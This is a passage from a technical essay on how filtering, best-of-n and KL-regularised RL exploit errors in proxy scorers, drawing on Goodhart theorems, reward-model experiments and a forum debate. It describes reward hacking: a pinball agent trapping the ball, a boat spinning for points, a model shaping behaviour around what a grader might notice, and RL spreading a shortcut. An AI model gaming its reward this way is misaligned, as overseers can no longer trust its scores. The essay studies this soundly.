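Carey tested quantilizers in three simple control tasks and games in which the proxy reward could mislead: a car climbing a hill, a one-legged hopper and video pinball. The pinball agent could score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which the designer didn't want. The number of human demonstrations ranged from 380 to 3,835. RL on the proxy reward exploited its flaws in all three tasks, and the quantilizers earned more true reward than RL. But they clearly beat imitation of all the demonstrations only in the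 hopper task, with q = 0.01, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. In theory, the guarantee applied only to pinball. Carey notes that results may fall short of the theory because the proof concerns the ideal selected distribution, which a trained network only approximates.

### One faulty sentence in a million

In a comment on Buck's 2022 forum post about RL from human feedback, *Trying to disambiguate different questions about whether RLHF is “good”*, LawrenceC gave an example that shows how a density cap differs from a KL penalty. Suppose a model can write a million normal sentences, with scores spread evenly between 0 and 100, and one faulty sentence with a score of 100,000. It starts out equally likely to write any of them.

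Keeping only sentences that score above 99 leaves about 10,000 normal sentences and the faulty one, so the chance of drawing the faulty sentence is about 1 in 10,000. This is 100 times the original chance, the largest increase a 1% filter can produce, and it would be the same if the faulty sentence scored a billion. The normal sentences that pass average 99.5. Best-of-100 gives nearly the same result, because the faulty sentence wins whenever it is among the 100 draws, which also happens about 1 time in 10,000.

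With exponential weighting, the faulty sentence gets a weight of exp(100,000/β). Raising the normal sentences' average score from 50 to 51 requires a β of about 830. At that value, the faulty sentence outweighs all the normal ones combined by a factor of about 10^46, so the model would write nothing else.

A larger β does avoid the faulty sentence, but it also removes nearly all the pressure on the normal ones:

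| | Chance of the faulty sentence | Average score of normal sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Before selection | 1 in 1,000,000 | 50 |
| Keep scores above 99 | 1 in 10,000 | 99.5 |
| Exponential weighting, β = 830 | Almost certain | 51 |
| Exponential weighting, β = 7,200 | 1 in 2 | 50.12 |
| Exponential weighting, β = 21,700 | 1 in 10,000 | 50.04 |

This happens because KL grows only with the logarithm of the density ratio. A model that always writes the faulty sentence has a KL divergence of log(1,000,000), or 13.8 nats, so its penalty is 13.8β. For that penalty to outweigh a gain of nearly 100,000 points, β has to be about 7,200. At that β, a difference of 100 points between two normal sentences makes the higher-scoring one only 1.4% more likely than the other.

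Clipping the reward at 100 removes the problem, because the faulty sentence then only ties with the best normal ones. With β = 10, the normal sentences average 90 and the faulty one appears about once in 100,000 draws. With β = 0.5, the normal sentences average 99.5, as with the filter, and the faulty one appears about once in 5,000 draws. That is still twice the filter's rate, but capping the score also caps the density ratio under exponential weighting.

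The clip has to be close to the range of normal scores. With a clip at 1,000 and β = 10, the faulty sentence would still far outweigh the million others. The right limit is obvious in this example, but a developer with a real scorer would have to decide which high scores are deserved.

The most severe clip reduces the score to 1 above the cutoff and 0 below it. As β approaches zero, exponential weighting of this reward keeps everything above the cutoff in its original proportions and drops the rest, which is the filter's distribution. Another commenter in the thread, davidad, argued that minimising KL while always exceeding a reward threshold is in theory the same as filtering. But davidad doubted that gradient descent would reach this solution, because the model's outputs might collapse to a few answers before the KL penalty took effect.

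### What the KL divergence leaves out

KL is usually measured from the model that generates the answers for best-of-n and RL, but from the pool for a filter. If the pool consists of web text or another model's answers, a filter divergence of log 10 doesn't measure how far the kept examples are from what the model to be trained would write. Fine-tuning that model on the unfiltered pool could change it a great deal, even though the filter divergence would be zero. The two reference distributions are the same only when the model generated the pool itself, and even then the filter's formula describes the training set, not the trained model.

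The formula for a pool-wide filter gives the total divergence, which combines changes in the mix of prompts with changes in the answers to each prompt. In the earlier example of two prompts whose scores differ by 2, keeping the top 10% of the pool gives the usual 2.30 nats. About 0.63 of these come from selecting one prompt almost exclusively, and about 1.67 come from selecting better answers. With a fixed set of prompts, all of the KL from best-of-n and RL comes from changes in the answers.

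KL is an average, so it can also be small when a rare output has become far more common. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) considers a model that behaves as before most of the time but gives one output with a small probability α. If that output originally had a much smaller probability p, the divergence is roughly α·log(α/p). Suppose the model in the forum example writes the faulty sentence 1% of the time. The exact divergence is about 0.08 nats, far less than even a filter that keeps half of a pool would produce. But the faulty sentence is now 10,000 times as likely and raises the average score by about 1,000 points.

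A large divergence can also bring very little reward. Kwa and colleagues searched for strings of text that Starling, a 7-billion-parameter reward model, would score highly. A Llama 2 chat model that produced the best of these strings 1% of the time would have a divergence of 13.35 nats, because the model was originally so unlikely to produce that string. Its average reward would rise by less than 0.03. Selecting ordinary answers by score would raise the reward far more with the same divergence.

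Gao and colleagues advise against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization across methods, because some changes to a model increase the divergence without being related to the score, while small, well-targeted changes can transform the model's behaviour and barely increase it. In their experiments, RL used far more KL than best-of-n for a comparable effect. Even best-of-60,000 reached only about 10 nats, because its divergence grows with the logarithm of n. In RL without a KL penalty, the divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps.

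This result can differ from the bell-curve calculation, where exponential weighting gained the most score per nat, because that calculation describes the ideal solution and a real training run may be far from it. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that PPO and similar algorithms optimise substitutes that only approximate the objective with the KL penalty. Gao and colleagues also ran most of their RL with no explicit penalty, so the objective did not reward the model for reaching a high score with little change. When they measured the amount of optimisation by the proxy score itself, best-of-n and RL looked much more alike.

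## How do the scorer's errors concentrate among the selected examples?

The density ratio shows how strongly a method favours high scores, but a high score can come from high quality or from a mistake by the scorer. To separate the two, write the proxy score U as

U = V + X,

where V is true quality and X is the scorer's error. This holds for any scorer, because X is just the difference between the score and the quality. What selection does to quality depends on how X behaves.

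### Regression to the mean

In the mildest case, V and X are independent and both follow bell curves centred on zero. Write a for the variance of V and b for the variance of X. For an item with score u, the probability of each possible quality v is proportional to

exp(−v²/(2a)) × exp(−(u − v)²/(2b)).

The first factor reflects how common quality v is in the pool, and the second how common an error of u − v is. Completing the square in v turns the product into another bell curve, whose centre is

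E[V | U = u] = u · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(X)).

Expected quality is therefore a fixed fraction of the score, and the rest is expected error. If quality and error both have variance 1, the fraction is one half.

| Kept | Average score | Average true quality | Average error | Average true quality with a perfect scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 1.13 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.80 |
| Top 10% | 2.48 | 1.24 | 1.24 | 1.75 |
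| Top 1% | 3.77 | 1.88 | 1.88 | 2.67 |
| Top 0.1% | 4.76 | 2.38 | 2.38 | 3.37 |

Each tighter cutoff raises the true quality of the selected examples, but it also widens the gap between their scores and their quality. This scorer's errors average zero over the whole pool, yet it overrates the top-scoring 10% by 1.24 on average and the top 1% by 1.88. A developer who judged the filtered data by its scores would think it twice as good as it is.

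### The winner's curse and the optimizer's curse

Economists call a similar effect in auctions the winner's curse. When several firms bid for the same oil field, each relying on its own estimate of the oil, the winner is usually a firm that estimated too high. *The Optimizer's Curse* (James Smith and Robert Winkler, 2006) describes a version without rival bidders. Someone who chooses the option with the highest estimated value should expect it to be worth less than estimated, even if every estimate is right on average.

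The argument carries over to a top-k filter and doesn't need bell curves. Suppose that each item's score equals its true quality on average.

1. The k kept items have a total score at least as high as that of the k truly best items, because the filter takes the highest scores.
2. The expected total score of the k truly best items equals their total true quality.
3. No other k items have a higher total true quality than these.

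The kept items' expected total score is therefore at least as high as their expected total quality, and it is higher whenever errors can change which items the filter keeps.

Smith and Winkler propose shrinking each estimate towards the average, with less reliable estimates shrunk more. The formula above does this. If all scores are equally noisy, shrinking moves them all the same fraction of the way to the average, so it corrects the developer's expectations but doesn't change which examples are selected.

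When a scorer is noisier on some examples than on others, a filter that uses raw scores tends to pick the examples that the scorer judges least reliably. Suppose that half of a pool is familiar text, which the scorer rates with an error of standard deviation 0.5, and the other half is unfamiliar text, with an error of standard deviation 2. True quality has a standard deviation of 1 in both halves. The unfamiliar half then supplies 86% of the top 10%, and the kept examples have an average quality of 0.86. Shrinking the scores to account for their noise multiplies the familiar ones by 0.8 and the unfamiliar ones by 0.2. The familiar half then supplies 86% of the kept examples, and their average quality rises to 1.28.

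### A defect in one example out of a hundred

Random noise helps different items each time, while a systematic flaw always helps the same kind. Suppose that 1,000 of 100,000 examples have a defect, such as an invented citation, that adds 3 standard deviations to the score. Apart from this, the scorer is perfect. The ordinary examples' scores follow a bell curve centred on 0, and the defective ones' scores follow the same curve centred on 3. If Z is a draw from the standard bell curve, the cutoff t that keeps a fraction q of the pool solves

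0.99 × P(Z > t) + 0.01 × P(Z > t − 3) = q.

For q = 0.01, the solution is t = 2.67. Only 0.38% of ordinary examples exceed this cutoff. A defective example passes if it would have scored above −0.33 without the defect, and 63% of defective examples do.

| Kept | Cutoff | Ordinary examples | Defective examples | Defective share | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 1.33 | 9,048 | 952 | 9.5% | 1.64 |
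| Top 1% | 2.67 | 372 | 628 | 63% | 1.49 |
| Top 0.1% | 4.29 | 1 | 99 | 99% | 1.78 |

The 9.5% in the first row is already close to the maximum of 10% that the 1/q bound allows.

The last column assumes that the defect doesn't affect true quality. Average quality is still lower in the top 1% than in the top 10%, because mediocre examples with the defect displace excellent ones without it. It recovers in the top 0.1%, where almost every example has the defect and the scorer can again rank them by quality. If the defect also lowers true quality by 3 points while still adding 3 to the score, the averages drop to 1.35, −0.40 and −1.19 for the top 10%, 1% and 0.1%, so the top 1% is worse than the unfiltered pool.

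This flaw barely lowers the scorer's pairwise accuracy. Only about 2% of random pairs contain exactly one defective example, and the scorer gets nearly half of those wrong, so it ranks 99% of all pairs correctly. The noisy scorer from the earlier table, with both variances equal to 1, ranks only 75% correctly. Yet in the top 1%, the noisy scorer's examples have an average quality of 1.88, compared with 1.49 for the more accurate scorer. In the top 10%, the noisy scorer's average is 1.24, compared with 1.64 for the more accurate one. Which scorer is better depends on the cutoff, so accuracy over the whole pool isn't enough to choose between them.

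### Why the top of the ranking matters most

*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) describes the curve that determines these outcomes, m(u), which is the average true quality of the items at score quantile u. If a top-k filter keeps a fraction q of the items, their average quality is the average of m(u) from 1 − q to 1. For best-of-n, it is the average of m(u) over the whole range, weighted by the density ratio n·u^(n−1).

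Strict selection depends on the right-hand end of the curve, whereas ordinary accuracy tests draw on all of it. With best-of-64, about half of the winners come from the top 1% of scores. Gui and colleagues prove that best-of-n can get worse as n grows only if m(u) decreases somewhere, and that a flaw confined to the top fraction δ of scores has little effect until n approaches 1/δ. Similarly, a flaw in the top 0.1% of scores affects at most 1% of the examples that a 10% filter keeps, but can affect all the examples that a 0.1% filter keeps.

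### Light and heavy tails

How much random error concentrates among the selected examples depends mainly on how quickly errors become rarer as they get larger. Kwa and colleagues proved two theorems about selecting every item whose score exceeds a threshold t, as a filter does, as t rises without limit. Both theorems assume that error and quality are independent.

In the first theorem, the gain disappears. E[V | U ≥ t] returns to E[V], the average of the unfiltered pool, under three conditions:

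- V has a finite mean.
- X is subexponential, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. If X1 and X2 are independent errors, P(X1 + X2 > x) / P(X > x) approaches 2, so a very large sum is almost always due to one very large error.
- Extreme quality is much rarer than extreme error. For some p > 1, t^p × P(V > t) / P(X > t) approaches 0.

In the second theorem, E[V | U > t] grows without limit as t increases. The theorem requires V to have a finite mean and no upper limit. It also requires P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) to approach 0, which means that an error above t becomes less and less likely to exceed t + 1. Normally distributed error meets this last condition, but exponential error doesn't, because its ratio stays constant.

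The difference comes from how much quality helps an item reach a very high score. An item of quality 1 needs an error of 9 to score 10, while an item of quality 0 needs an error of 10. If errors follow a bell curve with variance 1, an error of 9 is about 13,000 times as likely as an error of 10, so a score of 10 is overwhelming evidence that the item has quality 1. If errors are instead heavy-tailed, with a density that falls with roughly the fourth power of their size, an error of 9 is only 1.5 times as likely as an error of 10. For a score of 100, the ratio is only 1.04, so with these errors very high scores contain almost no information about quality.

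The proof of the first theorem follows this idea by dividing the possible values of V into four ranges and showing that, given a very high score, V almost certainly lies in a range around zero. Within that range, the error's tail is so flat that a very high score is almost equally likely for every value of V, so V keeps its original distribution.

A small example shows how strict the cutoff must be before this matters. Half the items in a pool are good, with quality 1, and half are bad, with quality 0. The table gives the share of good items among those kept for three kinds of independent error, each with variance 1. Laplace error has exponential tails. The heavy-tailed error follows a Student t distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, where fewer degrees of freedom mean heavier tails.

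| Kept | Bell-curve error | Laplace error | Heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 50% | 69% | 75% | 77% |
| Top 10% | 87% | 80% | 84% |
| Top 1% | 95% | 80% | 73% |
| Top 0.1% | 97% | 80% | 62% |
| Top 0.01% | 99% | 80% | 56% |

Gui and colleagues prove this three-way pattern for any quality measure with upper and lower limits. When the scorer's errors follow a bell curve, the quality of the highest-scoring examples approaches its maximum. When the errors follow a Laplace distribution, quality levels off, and when they are heavy-tailed, it falls back to the pool's average.

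In the top half of the pool, the heavy-tailed scorer is the best of the three because most of its errors are small. In the top 10%, it is still better than the Laplace scorer. Its decline appears only under stricter selection, and when the tails are less heavy, the decline can appear much later. When Gui and colleagues simulated best-of-n up to n = 512, Student t errors with 6 or fewer degrees of freedom produced a clear decline at every level of correlation they tried. Errors with 30 degrees of freedom produced none, although in theory a decline must eventually come.

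Under heavy-tailed error, a developer can see scores rise steeply while quality falls. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) bound how fast the scores can rise. If the chance of a score exceeding t falls like exp(−t^θ), where a smaller θ means a heavier tail, the expected highest of n scores grows no faster than (log n)^(1/θ), up to a constant. Going from n = 10 to n = 1,000 multiplies this limit by 1.7 for bell-curve tails (θ = 2) but by 9 for θ = 0.5.

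### When the error depends on quality

Independence is the least realistic assumption in the theorems, since a scorer may well judge some kinds of answer more reliably than others. In their paper, Kwa and colleagues give an example in which the error averages zero at every level of quality and has light tails, but selection still goes wrong. V follows a standard normal distribution. The scorer makes no error on items with V above 1 or below −1, but its error on the items in between is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2.

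Almost every very high score then belongs to a middling item with a large positive error. About one item in 3.5 million scores above 5 on quality alone, while about one middling item in 190 does so because of a large error.

Kwa and colleagues give 0 as the limit of expected quality, which would mean that the whole gain disappears. The limit is actually 1. Among the middling items, a higher score still favours better quality, by a factor that grows like exp(t·v/4), so at extreme thresholds the selected items gather at the upper edge of the middle range. Their main point survives, because the same error applied independently to every item would let quality grow without limit. The damage is also large at ordinary cutoffs:

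| Kept | Average quality, errors on all items | Average quality, errors on middling items only |
|---|---|---|
| Top 10% | 0.78 | 0.47 |
| Top 1% | 1.19 | 0.34 |
| Top 0.1% | 1.51 | 0.42 |

Removing the scorer's errors on only the best and worst items makes the scorer more accurate but the filter worse. When the scorer makes errors on every item, it can overrate excellent items too, and they need a smaller overestimate than middling items to reach the top.

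Gui and colleagues found a more general rule for normally distributed errors whose spread varies with quality. If quality is bounded and errors are widest at one quality level, the items with extreme scores converge on that level. This happens because the spread of the error affects the log probability of a score s in proportion to s², while quality affects it only in proportion to s. Strict selection therefore finds the best items if errors are widest for them, but does worse than picking at random if errors are widest for the worst items. In the example above, the middling items all share the widest errors, so selection favors the best of them.

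Real reward models often have the harmful pattern, in which correct answers have the higher average score but incorrect answers have the wider spread. *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada, 2026) used six reward models to score 10,000 answers for each of 2,878 pairings of a maths or coding problem with a language model. Correct answers had the higher average in 89% of cases, and the full pattern appeared in 71% of all cases. For example, suppose correct answers have an average score of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1, and an equal number of incorrect answers have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5. If both sets of scores follow bell curves, correct answers make up 77% of the top 10%, 67% of the top 1% and 47% of the top 0.1%.

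The predicted collapse is much less common in practice than the pattern itself. With a small Skywork reward model, accuracy over all problems rose from 32.6% for best-of-32 to 37.3% for best-of-8,192, although it fell sharply on the problems where Yano and colleagues identified reward hacking. Overall accuracy also rose with three other reward models. One likely reason is that a wide spread can come from very low scores, which don't affect selection. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, for most of the reward models, the scores of incorrect answers had a longer tail below the average than above it.

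Two formal papers from 2025 also look beyond the simplest assumptions. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, conclude that when both quality and error have light tails, dependence between them doesn't change the nature of the effect. This is easy to see when V and X are jointly normal, because the earlier formula only gains a covariance term:

E[V | U = u] = u · (Var(V) + Cov(V, X)) / Var(U).

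Quality still changes in proportion to the score. Selection does harm only if the covariance is below −Var(V), so that the scorer's errors more than cancel the differences in quality. But joint normality also makes the spread of the error the same at every quality level, which excludes the kind of dependence in the example from Kwa and colleagues. For heavy-tailed error, Majka and El-Mhamdi construct a dependent case in which raising the score too far lowers true quality.

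*Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) studies the average value of the true goal among items above a score quantile, which are the items a top-k filter keeps. As the error's tail grows heavier relative to the goal's, the correlation between score and goal among these items first shrinks towards zero, making further selection useless, and then turns negative, at which point more selection does harm.

### How heavy are the tails of real reward models?

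Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, Starling and a smaller 1.4-billion-parameter model based on Pythia. They had both models score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and had Starling score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The Pythia model's scores looked roughly normal, as did Starling's scores for the Llama texts. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with one outlier that could indicate a heavy tail. Random sampling rarely reaches extreme scores, but even the best string from the direct search described earlier scored only 2.24, compared with an average of 0.33 for the Llama texts.

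Yano and colleagues fitted standard curves to the scores of a Pythia model's answers to maths problems. For one reward model, a normal curve passed a goodness-of-fit test for the correct answers in 47% of cases, and one that allows for skew passed in 74%. A Laplace curve, which has heavier tails, passed in only 23%.

This evidence suggests light tails, but it has serious gaps. Both groups measured the distribution of scores, not errors. Kwa and colleagues argue that light-tailed scores usually imply light-tailed errors, because heavy tails in quality and error would otherwise have to cancel out. A sample of 30,000 also contains little information about events rarer than 1 in 30,000. Gui and colleagues prove that even a tiny amount of heavy-tailed error mixed in eventually brings quality back to the average, and that no finite pool can rule this out.

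Light tails also can't explain why Gao and colleagues saw true quality fall under strong optimisation. By the second theorem, true quality should keep rising if the error is light-tailed and independent of it. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the error isn't independent of quality, but they also mention that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier tails than the open ones.

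Gui and colleagues checked the quality of top-scoring answers more directly, using public data covering 13 reward models and five tasks, with 32 answers to each prompt. They compared the four highest-scoring answers with the average answer to the same prompt, which amounts to testing a per-prompt filter that keeps the top 12.5%. In 6 of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, the top four answers were correct less often than the average answer. All six were on MBPP+, a test of short Python programs.

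On MBPP+, best-of-32 with a 7-billion-parameter Starling model was 16.5 percentage points less accurate than a single random answer. With a 340-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model, it was 7.6 points less accurate, so large reward models can fail too. Kwa and colleagues found that Starling's scores looked normal on ordinary text, but this evidently doesn't ensure that the highest-scoring programs work.

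Changing the format of a scorer's input can also make its top-ranked examples worse than average. Gui and colleagues gave the Tulu 3 reward model only the answers to 500 maths problems, without the questions or the usual chat format. Its accuracy in ranking answers fell from 74% to 58%, and its top 1% went from 5.4 points more accurate than average to 3.1 points less accurate. When they kept the chat format and replaced each question with a fixed placeholder, the top 1% was still 4.9 points more accurate than average. The unfamiliar format may therefore have done more harm than the missing question. A filter that scores bare documents with a reward model trained on conversations could have the same problem.

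In the same experiments, average ranking accuracy on the public data predicted where a limit on n would help almost as well as a direct measure of the tail did. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, predictions from average accuracy scored 0.97 and those from the tail measure scored 0.98, a difference that could be noise. Most of the reward models that failed at the top were also poor at ranking programs in general. In theory, though, average accuracy can miss a bad tail completely, as in the defect example.

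The spread of the scores in the upper tail, measured without checking any answers, scored only 0.36, which is a reason not to infer the size of a scorer's errors from the shape of its scores. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) nevertheless outperformed several fixed selection rules by estimating the score tail for each prompt and selecting more cautiously when it was heavy. Hsu, Lei and Chen call a tail heavy when many answers score close to the maximum, which isn't what the term means in the theorems. Gui and colleagues lacked the data to compare the two approaches directly.

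## Does RL exploit scorer errors that filtering would leave alone?

The calculations so far treat each method as making existing answers more or less common. RL also changes the network that writes the answers. It could therefore raise the score with kinds of answers that the original model rarely wrote, and exploit scorer errors that would seldom affect a filter.

### The argument from broken correlations

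In the 2022 forum post, Buck wrote that RL from human feedback didn't seem worse than prompting or filtering as a way of making a model helpful. A commenter, davidad, replied with an argument in four steps:

1. Human raters make systematic mistakes. For example, they approve of an impressive invented answer much more readily than of "I don't know".
2. A model that has learned to predict internet text has picked up some of its correlations. Text that looks well reasoned is more often coherent and consistent with other sources, so the features that raters like tend to come with the qualities that raters want.
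3. RL pushes the model towards the features that raters like, whether or not the qualities come with them, and so breaks the correlations.
4. Filtering chooses among answers in which the correlations still hold, so an answer that passes is more likely to have the qualities too.

The filtering davidad described means generating answers and discarding those with low ratings. The same reasoning applies to filtering a pool of training examples, provided that nobody wrote them to please the scorer. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, davidad claims that RL adds a causal effect. The regressional effect, in which selection favours items whose scores are too high by chance, occurs with both filtering and RL.

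Another commenter, Erik Jenner, described the difference using two variables, a score X and a quality Y, which follow bell curves and are positively correlated. Suppose both have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and their correlation is 0.5. Among 1,000 pairs, the one with the highest X has, on average, an X of 3.24 and a Y of 1.62. Training could instead change the distribution so that a typical X is 3.09, the old 99.9th percentile. If it moves only the average of X, the average of Y stays at 0. Jenner didn't know which kind of change RL makes in practice.

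### A model with three parts

Sam Marks, with Eric Neyman and Drake Thomas, worked out an example in the thread under Buck's post. A model's output combines contributions from three parts:

- A makes the output both true and persuasive.
- B makes it true and has no effect on persuasiveness.
- C makes it persuasive and has no effect on truth.

The contributions a, b and c are independent draws from bell curves. The weights α, β and γ can't be negative and must add up to 1:

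truth T = αa + βb

persuasiveness P = αa + γc

The scorer measures only P, but the developer wants T.

Let a and b average 1, let c average 2, and give all three a standard deviation of 1. Start with α = 0.5 and β = γ = 0.25. Average truth is then 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 = 0.75, and average persuasiveness is 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 = 1. The two are correlated because both contain αa. Their covariance is 0.5² = 0.25, and the variance of P is 0.5² + 0.25² = 0.3125. Dividing the first by the second gives a slope of 0.8:

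E[T | P = p] = 0.75 + 0.8 × (p − 1).

In general the slope is 1 / (1 + (γσ_C / ασ_A)²), where σ_A and σ_C are the standard deviations of a and c. (The formula in Marks's comment leaves out the square.) More persuasive outputs are truer on average, so keeping the most persuasive 10% raises average truth to 1.53.

Suppose that RL keeps the three parts fixed and changes only their weights. Average persuasiveness is α × 1 + γ × 2, so a unit of weight adds 2 if it is on C, 1 if it is on A and nothing if it is on B. RL therefore moves all the weight to C, and truth falls to zero.

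| | Weights on A, B, C | Average persuasiveness | Average truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.75 |
| Top 10% of its outputs | 0.50, 0.25, 0.25 | 1.98 | 1.53 |
| Model after RL | 0, 0, 1 | 2.00 | 0 |
| Model fitted to the top 10% | about 0.68, 0.06, 0.26 | 1.20 | 0.74 |

The filter and RL reach almost the same score here, but their effects on truth are very different. The outcome depends on which part raises the score most easily. If c averaged 0.5 instead of 2, RL would put all the weight on A, and average truth would rise from 0.75 to 1.

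Marks concluded that RL strengthens an ability according to how much it causes high scores, while filtering depends only on how the ability correlates with them.

The 1.53 in the last row of the table describes the selected outputs, not a model trained on them. If the developer fine-tunes the same three-weight model to imitate those outputs, the maximum-likelihood fit returns truth to about where it began. No choice of weights can do much better, because a and b average only 1 and the weights can't exceed 1 in total. In this example, filtering avoids the collapse, but fine-tuning on the filtered outputs loses the gain.

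### Does the example depend on its limits?

Paul Christiano objected that the model in the example can't produce the distribution that filtering produces. Its weights must add up to 1, so any training that adds persuasiveness through C must reduce truth. Filtering can increase both because it draws many samples and picks the best. Marks was also uneasy about assuming that the weights add up to 1. If each weight could rise to 1 independently, RL would raise both α and γ to 1, and the score would give no reason to change β. Average persuasiveness would be 3, and average truth would be 1.25, up from 0.75.

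Buck replied to davidad that the optimum of RL with a KL penalty is the exponentially weighted distribution. In Bayesian terms, the starting model is the prior, exp(r/β) acts as the likelihood, and the optimum is the posterior, where β is the weight on the penalty. A filter also updates the starting distribution, but on the simpler evidence that the score exceeded a cutoff.

Both updates multiply an answer's probability by a number that depends only on its score, so the mix of good and bad answers at each score stays the same. Ideal RL therefore doesn't break the correlation between score and quality. As with the curve that Gui and colleagues describe, average quality depends only on how expected quality varies with the score in the original distribution, and on which scores the method favours. The same is true of best-of-n. In the three-part example, expected truth rises in a straight line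 with the score, so a filter, best-of-n and ideal RL would all give an average truth of 1.55 at an average persuasiveness of 2. If the relationship isn't a straight line, the methods can differ, but only because they favour different ranges of scores.

The dispute is about how close real training comes to that ideal. In Jenner's two-variable example, a KL penalty does much to preserve a strong correlation but little to preserve a weak one. Raising the average of X by d while Y follows along the regression line requires a KL divergence of d²/2 nats. Raising it while Y's average stays fixed requires d²/(2(1 − ρ²)), where ρ is the correlation. With d = 3.09 and ρ = 0.5, these are 4.8 and 6.4 nats, so breaking the correlation requires a third more. It requires more than five times as much with ρ = 0.9, and only 4% more with ρ = 0.2.

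Real RL may not reach the optimum. Marks thought the reweighted distribution might be too strange for a fine-tuned network to approximate well. The weight on the penalty also has to be right, as the faulty-sentence example showed. LawrenceC pointed to the extra KL that RL used in the experiments by Gao and colleagues, so those models weren't at the optimum. Buck noted that RL and best-of-n gave similar gold scores at the same proxy score in those experiments, so the extra changes needn't have been harmful.

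Marks was sceptical of the example for a different reason. It predicts that best-of-n won't cause overoptimization, but experiments find that it does, so the example can't be the main explanation of what goes wrong with real reward models.

### How hard would a filter have to select?

Jenner suspected that filtering might look safer only because people rarely filter hard enough to get answers that raters like as much as those of an RL-trained model. In the example, the top 10% happened to match RL, but only because c averaged 2. Marks estimated that matching RL takes on the order of exp(μ²) outputs, where μ is the average of c. Keeping the other numbers as before gives:

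| Average of c | Average persuasiveness after RL | Original outputs needed, on average, to find one as persuasive | Average truth at that persuasiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 27 | 1.55 |
| 4 | 4 | 260,000 | 2.75 |
| 8 | 8 | 3 × 10²² | 5.15 |

RL gives zero truth in every row, so filtering would be far better if it were feasible, but in the last row it isn't. LawrenceC made a similar point about real models, in which RL often finds sentences that the starting model would write less than once in 10 trillion attempts. LawrenceC also doubted that picking the best of 10 trillion samples would be safe.

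The last column depends on the straight line continuing far beyond the observed scores. Jenner described how it might bend. Raters may prefer simple answers because they feel surer about judging them, and the simplest answer that looks right may often be false. The highest ratings would then go to bad answers, and a strict enough filter would select them. davidad expected some of the most approved answers to be among the most useful, but granted that others would be useless. A filter based only on approval can't separate the useful answers from the useless ones, so the result depends on how common each kind is.

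Rohin Shah expected filtering to suffer more than RL from these extremal effects. RL can reach a high score by changing how the model works, whereas filtering can reach it only by drawing ever more extreme samples. Buck thought that nobody can say which method is worse at a given score without further assumptions about how scores and true quality vary together. That seems right for ideal RL, but a comparison with real RL also requires knowing what the weight updates do.

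Roger Dearnaley proposed applying the scorer to the pretraining corpus, or to text from people or a weaker model, instead of to the model's own output. A very capable model then can't get high scores through persuasion, because it didn't write the text. But much of the feedback concerns text unlike anything the model would write, so training probably needs more feedback.

### Does RL strengthen whatever pleases the grader?

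RL might reinforce particular tricks that earn reward, or it might teach a model to work out what its grader will reward. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) calls the first reward-hacking and the second reward-seeking, and gives examples of each without the other. A game-playing agent that spins a boat in circles to collect points is reward-hacking, even though it has no concept of a grader. A model can also be reward-seeking while behaving as intended, for example when it decides not to fake a test result because a grader might notice.

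Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, studied how unrewarded traits spread. Let s be the amount of some trait in an answer, and let ω be the answer's density ratio across one training update. The new average of s is the old average of ω × s. Since ω averages 1,

change in the average trait = Cov(ω, s).

Biologists know this as the Price equation, and it doesn't require the trait to cause the reward. In a simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, Soubki and colleagues rewarded a hidden quality and tracked a trait that had no effect on reward. The trait became more common when it was positively correlated with quality and less common when negatively correlated. The equation also describes a top-k filter, where ω is 1/q for the kept examples and 0 for the rest. It is therefore too simple to say that RL selects for causes of reward and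 filtering for correlates, because RL can also spread traits that only correlate with reward.

Their language model experiment comes closer to davidad's third step. They trained a small Qwen model on multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a suggested answer from "another person". The suggestion was right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They then gave the model 512 questions with different wrong suggestions and checked whether its answers changed to match.

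When suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time, the wrong ones had almost no effect by the end of training. At 50%, one run in three ended with the model following almost every wrong suggestion, and at both 75% and 90%, two runs in three did. Models trained without suggestions answered 99% of the questions correctly, so they could learn the arithmetic. The reward contained no errors, but RL had strengthened a shortcut that usually worked in training and failed when suggestions stopped being reliable.

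A filter could teach the same shortcut. Suppose a model guesses at random among four options and the suggestions are right 75% of the time. A quarter of its answers would match the suggestion, and keeping only the correct answers would raise that share to three quarters. Soubki and colleagues didn't train a model on such a set, so it isn't clear whether SFT would have made the habit as strong.

The larger difference may be that RL reinforces behaviours repeatedly. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), each batch of RL reinforces a behaviour in proportion to its share of the answers multiplied by its average advantage, which is how far its reward exceeds that of other answers to the same prompt. A behaviour that earns extra reward becomes more common, so the next batch reinforces it more strongly. A filter that keeps a fraction q of a fixed pool increases the behaviour's share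 only once, by a factor of at most 1/q. The report found that a model's behaviour after SFT helped to predict its behaviour after RL, but that some behaviours became much more or less common during RL.

### Evidence on reward-seeking

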